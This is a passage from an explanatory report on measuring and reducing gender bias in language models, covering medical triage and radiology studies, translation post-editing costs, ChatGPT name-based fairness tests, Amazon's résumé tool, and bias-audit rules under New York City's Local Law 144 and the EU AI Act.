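| DeepSeek V3.1 | Plain | 12.0% | 2.15 | 0.54 |
| | Told to ignore demographics | 11.3% | 2.12 | 0.51 |
| | Name, age and gender removed | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.45 |
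| Mistral Small 3.2 | Plain | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| | Told to ignore demographics | 34.3% | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| | Name, age and gender removed | 13.5% | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Plain | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| | Told to ignore demographics | 38.1% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| | Name, age and gender removed | 4.8% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Plain | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| | Told to ignore demographics | 48.9% | 0.96 | 0.37 |
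| | Name, age and gender removed | 63.5% | 0.99 | 0.21 |

With the plain prompt, DeepSeek had the clearest bias against women. It rated the woman as less urgent in about 8% of all pairs and the man as less urgent in about 4%. Telling it to ignore demographics hardly helped. The same instruction reduced Gemini's smaller bias without lowering its accuracy, but it made Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano much less consistent, and GPT-4.1 Nano then rated the man as less urgent more often than the woman.

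Removing the name, age and gender worked best for Gemini, whose answers then differed in only 0.5% of pairs. Without these details, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining difference is probably random. Nemotron still gave different levels to 63.5% of these pairs, so its 43.8% under the plain prompt may reflect unstable answers more than gender bias. For DeepSeek, the share of differing pairs barely changed, but the disadvantage to women disappeared. The ratio is therefore the better sign of bias in that model, because random variation should affect women and men equally.

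Every model's triage levels matched the hospital's less closely after the removal. Age matters in triage, so removing it could explain some of the drop. Agreement with the hospital is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the nurses who set the original levels may have underestimated women's needs. Some errors were serious whatever the patient's gender. With the plain prompt, Gemini put 78% of the patients who needed resuscitation in the second level.

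The fourth prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, lowered agreement in all five models and made four of them less consistent within pairs. Gemini's agreement fell to 0.01, which is so low that a fault in the test procedure may have contributed. Young and Matthews also stress that they tested written cases and not real triage, where a nurse can see how a patient looks, breathes and walks.

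Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, reached a more favourable conclusion about step-by-step reasoning. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published cases and varied the patient's sex and race. GPT-5 was the most accurate, getting 81% to 82% of cases right when given written descriptions of the images. None of the prompts significantly changed overall accuracy.

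Four of the 72 comparisons between women and men were statistically significant, and accuracy was higher for women in three of them. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce three or four, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Three of the four appeared with the basic prompt and none with step-by-step reasoning, which Horiuchi and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning may reduce bias. But each prompt had only 24 such comparisons, so the drop from three to none could easily be chance, and there may have been little gender bias to remove.

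Both trials excluded conditions tied to one sex. They therefore tested whether a prompt can stop gender from affecting an answer when it should not, but not whether the model still uses a patient's sex when the diagnosis depends on it.

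## Effects measured on users and in deployed systems

Audits in hiring and health care examine what a model writes but not how it affects people. Studies that measure effects on people are much rarer. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues found this in *What the Harm?* (2024), which searched the main archive of language-processing research for work on gender in machine translation. Of 105 relevant papers, 24 involved people in assessing bias, and 18 of those only had people judge the quality of the output. Five papers surveyed people the bias might affect, and one worked with a community. Savoldi and colleagues then ran an experiment on the work that biased translations create for users.

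### The cost of correcting a translation

English often leaves a person's gender unstated where Italian, Spanish and German have to mark it. A woman who translates her English biography with a program may get back a text about a man, which she then has to correct.

To measure that work, Savoldi and colleagues had 88 people correct translations by Google Translate: 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students with a good command of English. For each set of 250 sentences, participants produced one corrected version with feminine forms and one with masculine forms. Each person worked equally on both genders, but nobody corrected the same sentence twice. Participants were told to fix only essential errors and to make sure the gender was right. They did not know the purpose of the study.

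The table gives the total time for 250 sentences and the number of sentences that participants changed. The students corrected the same kind of text as the professionals in the third row.

| Language and text | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender clear in the English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, speakers talking about themselves | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
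| Italian, gender unclear | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, gender unclear | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
| German, gender unclear | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, gender unclear, students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 8 min | 221 | 64 |

The feminine versions took about twice as long to edit on average and needed 12.7 edits per 100 words, compared with 4.0 for the masculine versions. That is about 3.2 times as many, although the paper's introduction gives the ratio as four. Most masculine versions needed no correction because Google Translate tends to use masculine forms by default.

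The gap was smallest when the English made the gender clear with a word such as "she" or "he". Even then, feminine versions took 36% longer, so stating the gender, as gender tags also do, did not always produce the right forms.

The students worked faster than the professionals and had a wider gap between the genders. They corrected little besides the gendered words, so their times come closest to showing the effect of gender bias alone.

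Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what the extra work would cost. Under one common pricing scheme, a translator charges 35% of the full rate per word if the text needs fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% if it needs between 10 and 20. For the professionals' Italian texts, which averaged 5,629 words, the masculine version would cost €177.30 and the feminine version €202.63, or 14% more. The feminine texts needed 10.9 edits per 100 words, and with one fewer the prices would have been equal. Under another common scheme, the customer pays a fixed price per word whatever the gender, so the translator does the extra work unpaid.

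Automatic bias scores predicted this effort poorly. The usual score compares a translation with feminine and masculine reference versions and measures how much better it matches one than the other. Across sentences, this score had a correlation of −0.19 with the difference in edits and −0.18 with the difference in time. A negative correlation is expected, because a better match should mean less work, but one this weak accounts for less than 4% of the variation. COMET, a newer measure that usually agrees better with human judgements of quality, predicted the effort even less well.

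That is a weakness in task measures as well as intrinsic tests, since these scores come from a system's actual translations. However, the comparison covers only individual sentences from a single system, so it does not show whether a translation program with a better bias score would create less work overall.

Every sentence in the experiment mentioned someone whose gender the translation had to mark. This is typical of biographies and CVs, but the gap would be smaller in most other texts. However, the participants knew both languages and had instructions to look for gender errors. Savoldi and colleagues expect users with weaker language skills to struggle more, or to miss errors and send out a text that misgenders them.

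### Users' names in ChatGPT

People also tell chatbots their names, and ChatGPT can store a name for later conversations. In 2024, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name changed the answers. They did the study at OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, so they had access to real requests that outside researchers cannot see.

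They used 1.1 million English requests that paying customers had sent, mostly in late 2023, and tested six OpenAI models. The method has four steps:

1. Take the first message of a real conversation. Later messages may depend on what the chatbot answered, so the researchers could not replay a whole conversation.
2. Generate new answers to it as if the user had a typically female name, and others as if the user had a typically male name.
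3. Show GPT-4o a pair of answers without saying which name each belongs to. Ask whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. Repeat with the answers in the opposite order.
4. Subtract the matches that random variation could explain:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that would fit it if the names were swapped

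The subtraction matters because a chatbot may answer the same request differently each time. In one example, a user asks for project ideas for "ECE", which can refer to education or engineering. If the model uses each meaning half the time, whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the reverse. The net rate is then 25% − 25% = 0, as it should be when the name has no effect.

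In a random sample of requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% in all 66 tasks examined, which ranged from writing cover letters to debugging code. In GPT-4o-mini, the rate was roughly twice as high when ChatGPT got the name from its memory feature as when the user had entered it in a profile. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men in the quality of answers, such as their accuracy or clarity.

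OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for the public, also gives a figure of less than 1%, but that is a share of only the cases in which the name changed the answer, while the 0.1% is a share of all cases.

To check GPT-4o's judgement, Eloundou and colleagues had a varied group of people rate 50 pairs of answers to public requests. For gender, the average human rating correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4o's. Agreement was much weaker on subtler differences such as simplicity of language, where the correlation was only 0.48. GPT-4o judged that women got the answer in simpler language in 52.1% of pairs, but the researchers treat such findings as a demonstration of the method, not as firm results.

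They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. In 19 tasks, chosen partly because they showed bias, the final models' bias rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower. This is unusual evidence that training reduced a bias on requests from real users, although the training had many aims besides fairness. The result is compatible with Gadhia and colleagues' finding that post-training left the stereotyped pattern of occupations in OLMo 3's stories largely intact, because the two studies measured different things. The name test compares responses to users with different names, so a chatbot that made every engineer in its stories a man would score zero if it told the same stories to Ashley and Brian.

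Like other paired-input audits, the name test misses differences in how women and men write and what they ask about. The requests were real, but the answers were new ones that no user ever received. Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences between answers. The study is therefore a task measure with unusually realistic material.

OpenAI said in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard evaluations. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 document on that model's safety tests, OpenAI describes a smaller version with more than 600 requests. The user gives a name and then asks for something such as a fairy tale, and GPT-4o still rates the answers. OpenAI chose requests on which GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias. It considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in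 typical conversations. The estimate is reliable only if the same ratio holds for newer models, which may be biased on different requests.

### Decisions made with biased AI advice

When a model advises a person who makes the final decision, its bias affects the outcome only to the extent that the person follows the advice. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in models' advice on workplace questions, describes a hiring experiment on this, though it tested racial rather than gender bias. Without AI, people selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With recommendations from a biased AI, they selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

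The 90% figure is the maximum, not an average, and people may respond differently to gender bias, which could be easier or harder to notice. Still, the result gives employers reason to doubt that a recruiter will catch a model's errors. Participants chose evenly between the groups without AI, but not after they saw biased recommendations.

Such compliance could also pass most of a smaller bias into hiring decisions. The models in Rozado's audit chose the woman in 56.9% of pairs. If recruiters accepted 90% of those choices and reversed the other 10%, they would hire the woman in 55.5% of pairs (0.9 × 56.9% + 0.1 × 43.1%). That is 5.5 percentage points above an even split, compared with 6.9 for the models, so about 80% of the models' bias would remain. The 90% figure comes from an experiment on race, so this rough calculation is only an illustration.

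The experiment shows that people can adopt an AI's bias, but not that a model's answers to test questions predict its advice about real candidates. It therefore only partly supports the broader conclusion in *BiasLab* that preferences measured by questioning a model are not merely a laboratory artefact.

Evidence from medicine is more reassuring. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised study by Goh and colleagues, in which clinicians assessed written cases with help from ChatGPT. The chatbot did not introduce race or gender bias into their decisions or worsen any existing bias. This does not contradict the hiring experiment, which used an AI with a known bias. The medical study tested one product on one set of cases, and ChatGPT's advice on them may have contained little bias for the clinicians to adopt.

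### Amazon's résumé tool

The Reuters news article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported the best-known case of gender bias in hiring software. It relied on five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously.

According to their account, Amazon began building the tool in 2014 to score applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms in past applicants' résumés. Most of the résumés, which Amazon had collected over ten years, came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not treating women and men equally for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and it marked down graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured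 verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon then edited the programs to treat those particular terms as neutral, a simple form of debiasing. Dastin's sources said the models might still find other ways to discriminate. The experiments on word embeddings and biographies support that concern.

Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, well before the story became public in October 2018. Bias against women was one reason. Another was that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results.

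The Amazon case is good evidence that a real company's system learned to penalise signs of being a woman, but it does not show how much harm the tool did or whether debiasing worked. The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Dastin does not report how many stars a woman lost, how many women the tool ranked too low, or whether the edits reduced the bias, and does not identify any woman who missed an interview or a job because of the tool.

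### Outcomes before and after debiasing

The most direct evidence for a debiasing method would be a comparison of what happens to people before and after a developer applies it. None of these studies makes that comparison, though each contains part of it:

| Study or case | What it compares | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Savoldi and colleagues | People's work on feminine and masculine translations | A debiased version of the system |
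| Eloundou and colleagues | Answers before and after a stage of training | Any effect on users |
| Racial bias experiment in *BiasLab* | Decisions with biased advice and without AI | Advice from a debiased system |
| Amazon's tool | Nothing systematic, although Amazon edited the programs | Measurements before and after the edits |

Machine translation is probably the easiest place to fill this gap, because researchers already have a way to measure the effect on people. They could have one group of translators correct the output of the original system and a similar group correct the output of a debiased one. The quantity of interest would be

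change in gap = (feminine time − masculine time) with the debiased system − (feminine time − masculine time) with the original system

For Italian sentences with unclear gender, the professionals took 158 minutes for the feminine version and 57 for the masculine one, a gap of 101 minutes. Suppose that with a debiased system the times were 100 and 70 minutes. The gap would fall by 71 minutes to 30, with 58 minutes of the reduction coming from less work on feminine translations and 13 from more work on masculine ones. Researchers would need to report both times, since a method could also close the gap by making the masculine translations worse.

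## The case for testing debiased models where they will be used

A developer who calls a model "debiased" can often point only to a better score on a general test. Several researchers think a buyer needs more than that. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise engineers to concentrate on the harms of a specific application and test for bias there. Lum and colleagues want evaluations tailored to each context of use. The argument behind this advice has three premises and a conclusion:

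1. The harm a biased system does depends on the decision it informs.
2. General tests do not reliably predict bias in that decision.
3. Debiasing a model can leave bias in the decision unchanged or make it worse.
4. Therefore, anyone who claims that a model is debiased needs evidence from the setting where people will use it.

The same error can matter a great deal in one setting and very little in another. A hiring program does the most damage when it rejects qualified people, so an evaluator should compare how often it does that to women and to men. A program that picks benefit claims for fraud investigation harms the people it wrongly flags, so false alarms matter more in that setting.

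The main evidence for the second premise comes from the correlation studies, including Lum and colleagues' finding that general tests were no better than chance at picking the least biased model. Katô and Miyao found strong correlations, but only when the test used the task's own words. Developers have still cited general tests. Google and Anthropic both tested models on the question-answering benchmark BBQ, and in 2023 Anthropic pointed to Claude 2's improvement over Claude 1.

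The third premise rests on experiments with Bias in Bios. Prost and colleagues found that hard debiasing widened the gap between women and men, and Steed and colleagues found that even drastic changes to a pre-trained model hardly affected it. Debiasing has worked in other experiments, but developers cannot predict which result they will get.

The conclusion applies only to claims about how a model treats people in use. A developer who reports that a method halved a StereoSet score needs no further evidence for that narrower claim, but customers may take it as a promise about how the model will treat job applicants. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on untested measures may mislead others about fairness, work on the wrong problem and feel a false sense of security.

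### Too many uses to test

A general-purpose chatbot has too many uses for anyone to test them all. Lum and colleagues found that bias in one writing task did not predict bias in another, so testing some uses may not reveal bias in the rest. Stańczak and Augenstein also favour testing a method on each new task, but accept that this may be expensive.

Testing is more manageable if different organisations share it. The developer of a chatbot can test a sample of common requests, as OpenAI did with 66 tasks, while a company that uses the chatbot to screen applicants tests only that use. Some laws also focus on particular uses. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of some hiring software, and the European Union's AI Act has special rules for uses it classes as high-risk.

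A company that tests software in its own use can find bias by comparing inputs with outputs, but this is often not enough to explain or repair the bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of the New York law, points out that most employers lease their software, and that neither they nor their auditors usually have access to its training data or inner workings.

### Missing data on gender

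To compare real women and men, an employer has to know each applicant's sex, and many applicants don't report it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published under New York City's Local Law 144. In 83% of them, data on sex or race was missing for some applicants. Auditors cannot guess the missing data from names, because the city does not allow inferred data.

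Paired-input audits avoid the problem, since the auditor chooses the gender on each application, but they cannot fully replace data on real applicants.

An auditor can also report how much the missing data could matter. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The women's selection rate is 90% of the men's. Gerchick and colleagues' method assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and that the tool selected either none or all of them:

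lowest rate for women = 45 / (100 + 20) = 37.5%

highest rate for women = (45 + 20) / (100 + 20) = 54.2%

With the men's rate held at 50%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that such an extreme case is unlikely. An employer also knows how many of the 20 the tool selected, which narrows the range.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. Gender is not in that category, so the restriction mainly affects audits that combine gender with sensitive data, for instance to test how a tool treats women from ethnic minorities. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough,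 and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

### Results that do not carry over

A test in one setting may not predict how a model behaves in another. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring audit, for example, adding a company description was enough to bring out bias.

This weakens the case for general tests even more, because they are further from any real use. It also means that a domain test's result applies only to one version of a model, with one prompt, for one kind of job. A careful developer will state those limits and test again when the model, prompt or kind of job changes.

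Local Law 144 lets an employer that is using a tool for the first time rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if they hired for different kinds of job, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). After that, the employer can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit.

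### Harm where no decision follows

The first premise leaves out representational harm, which can occur without anyone making a decision. Lum and colleagues chose bedtime stories as one of their tasks because stereotyped stories might influence which jobs children think are open to them. They also suggest that people learning English from biased exercises could get into the habit of using certain words in certain contexts. Corvi and colleagues would count some of this as harm regardless of what the reader later believes.

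The objection is right, and the premise should refer to how people use a system's output, including to make decisions. The conclusion still holds. Someone who wants to know whether a model writes stereotyped bedtime stories should examine its bedtime stories, because its answers about pronouns are a poor guide to them. The evaluator then measures how the stories portray people rather than who gets a job. The harms of biased portrayals and biased decisions can also overlap. Lum and colleagues note that a product team that plans around biased descriptions of imaginary users may neglect the needs of real ones.

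### What intrinsic tests are still good for

Intrinsic tests take little effort to run and can reveal a problem before anyone has built an application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe how researchers first used the word-association test as an indicator of bias, and how later researchers used it to predict how biased a system would be. They call this shift a "somewhat muddy logical journey".

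A high score on an intrinsic test is still a good reason to investigate a model. Intrinsic tests can also help find a cause, as they did when Prost and colleagues examined why hard debiasing had failed. But they cannot establish that a product is fair. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues propose making task measures easier to use by publishing more test sets and labelled data, and they released their own test set for hate speech.

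### An evaluation of one résumé screener

Suppose a company hires support technicians and wants a language model to score every résumé. Recruiters will read only the résumés above a cut-off, about a quarter of the total. The vendor offers an original version of the model and a debiased one. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

When a model decides whether a recruiter reads an application, it affects everyone who applies for the job. The worst error here is rejecting a qualified person, so the measure is the true positive rate gap, which is the difference between the shares of qualified women and qualified men whose applications the model passes to the recruiter.

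The inputs should be as close as possible to what the model will process. The company takes 1,000 recent applications for the same job, 400 from women and 600 from men, and uses the prompt, job advertisement and cut-off it plans to use in practice. Two experienced recruiters read each résumé without names or pronouns and judge whether the person is qualified. They may still react to gendered wording, but less than if they knew who had applied. The company should treat their judgments, not past hiring decisions, as the right answers, because a model that copied the prejudices of past recruiters would look perfect when measured against those decisions.

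They find 100 qualified women and 150 qualified men. The company then runs both versions of the model on all 1,000 applications.

| Invented result | Original version | Debiased version |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified women above the cut-off | 60 of 100 (60%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Qualified men above the cut-off | 105 of 150 (70%) | 102 of 150 (68%) |
| True positive rate gap | −10 points | −2 points |
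| All women above the cut-off | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 98 of 400 (24.5%) |
| All men above the cut-off | 160 of 600 (26.7%) | 152 of 600 (25.3%) |
| Share of those above the cut-off who are qualified | 66% | 67% |

The last row is a check on accuracy. The debiased version sends recruiters slightly more qualified people than the original does, so narrowing the gap has not made the screening worse.

The sample is too small to measure either gap well. The margin of error on each gap is about 12 points, so chance alone could produce a 10-point gap. The company would need nearly 1,100 qualified applicants of each gender to reduce the margin to 4 points.

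The comparison between the two versions is more precise, because both judged the same people. Suppose the debiased version accepts eight qualified women whom the original rejected, and rejects two whom the original accepted. Among qualified men, it accepts three whom the original rejected and rejects six whom the original accepted. The gap then shrinks by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 7. The company has some evidence that debiasing helped, but it still doesn't know how large the remaining gap is.

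A paired-input audit, which scores the same résumés with the names swapped, could help explain the gap. If swapping the names changes few decisions but the gap persists, the model is probably responding to something else in the résumés. The company should also score some unchanged résumés twice to measure how often the model's decisions vary by chance.

After launch, the company should rerun its test set whenever the vendor updates the model or someone edits the prompt or the cut-off. Recruiters also need to read a random sample of the rejected résumés, because otherwise nobody will discover the qualified people the model missed. If recruiters read some applications without the model's help, the company can compare interviews and job offers with and without it, a comparison none of the hiring audits made.

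### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, would cover this screener if the job were based at an office in the city. Employers may not use an automated tool to assess applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool.

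The audit must give each group's selection rate, by sex, by race or ethnicity and by the two combined, along with an impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

The original screener's impact ratio for women is 22.5% / 26.7%, or 0.84. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. The original screener is above that threshold even though it rejected 40% of the qualified women and 30% of the qualified men, because the ratio is calculated without regard to who is qualified.

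For tools that give scores, the audit reports the share of each group scoring above the median, even if the employer's cut-off is much higher. A tool could place equal shares of women and men above the median but unequal shares in the top quarter. The law doesn't require accuracy figures or a comparison before and after debiasing.

The law also doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It doesn't cover software that searches for people who have not applied, such as a program that looks for surgeons on the web.

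Few employers seem to have published audits. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have been exempt, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the lack of published audits "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a company is exempt or ignoring the law. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer that publishes a bad result may face a much larger discrimination claim.

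The published audits contain little sign of gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the 116 audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but none of those ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. These results are weak evidence that the tools are fair, because of the missing data and because some audits did not use real applicants. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so those scores give no information about the tool.

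Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025, but that could change. *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes an enforcement agency with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on decisions made by algorithms. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

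### The EU AI Act

The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to have procedures to detect, prevent and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Employment is one of the high-risk fields, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Developers will also have to monitor their systems after release, and the European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

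None of these duties applies yet to hiring software. The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and other stand-alone uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The law's high-risk rules will apply to a résumé screener already on the market by 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.
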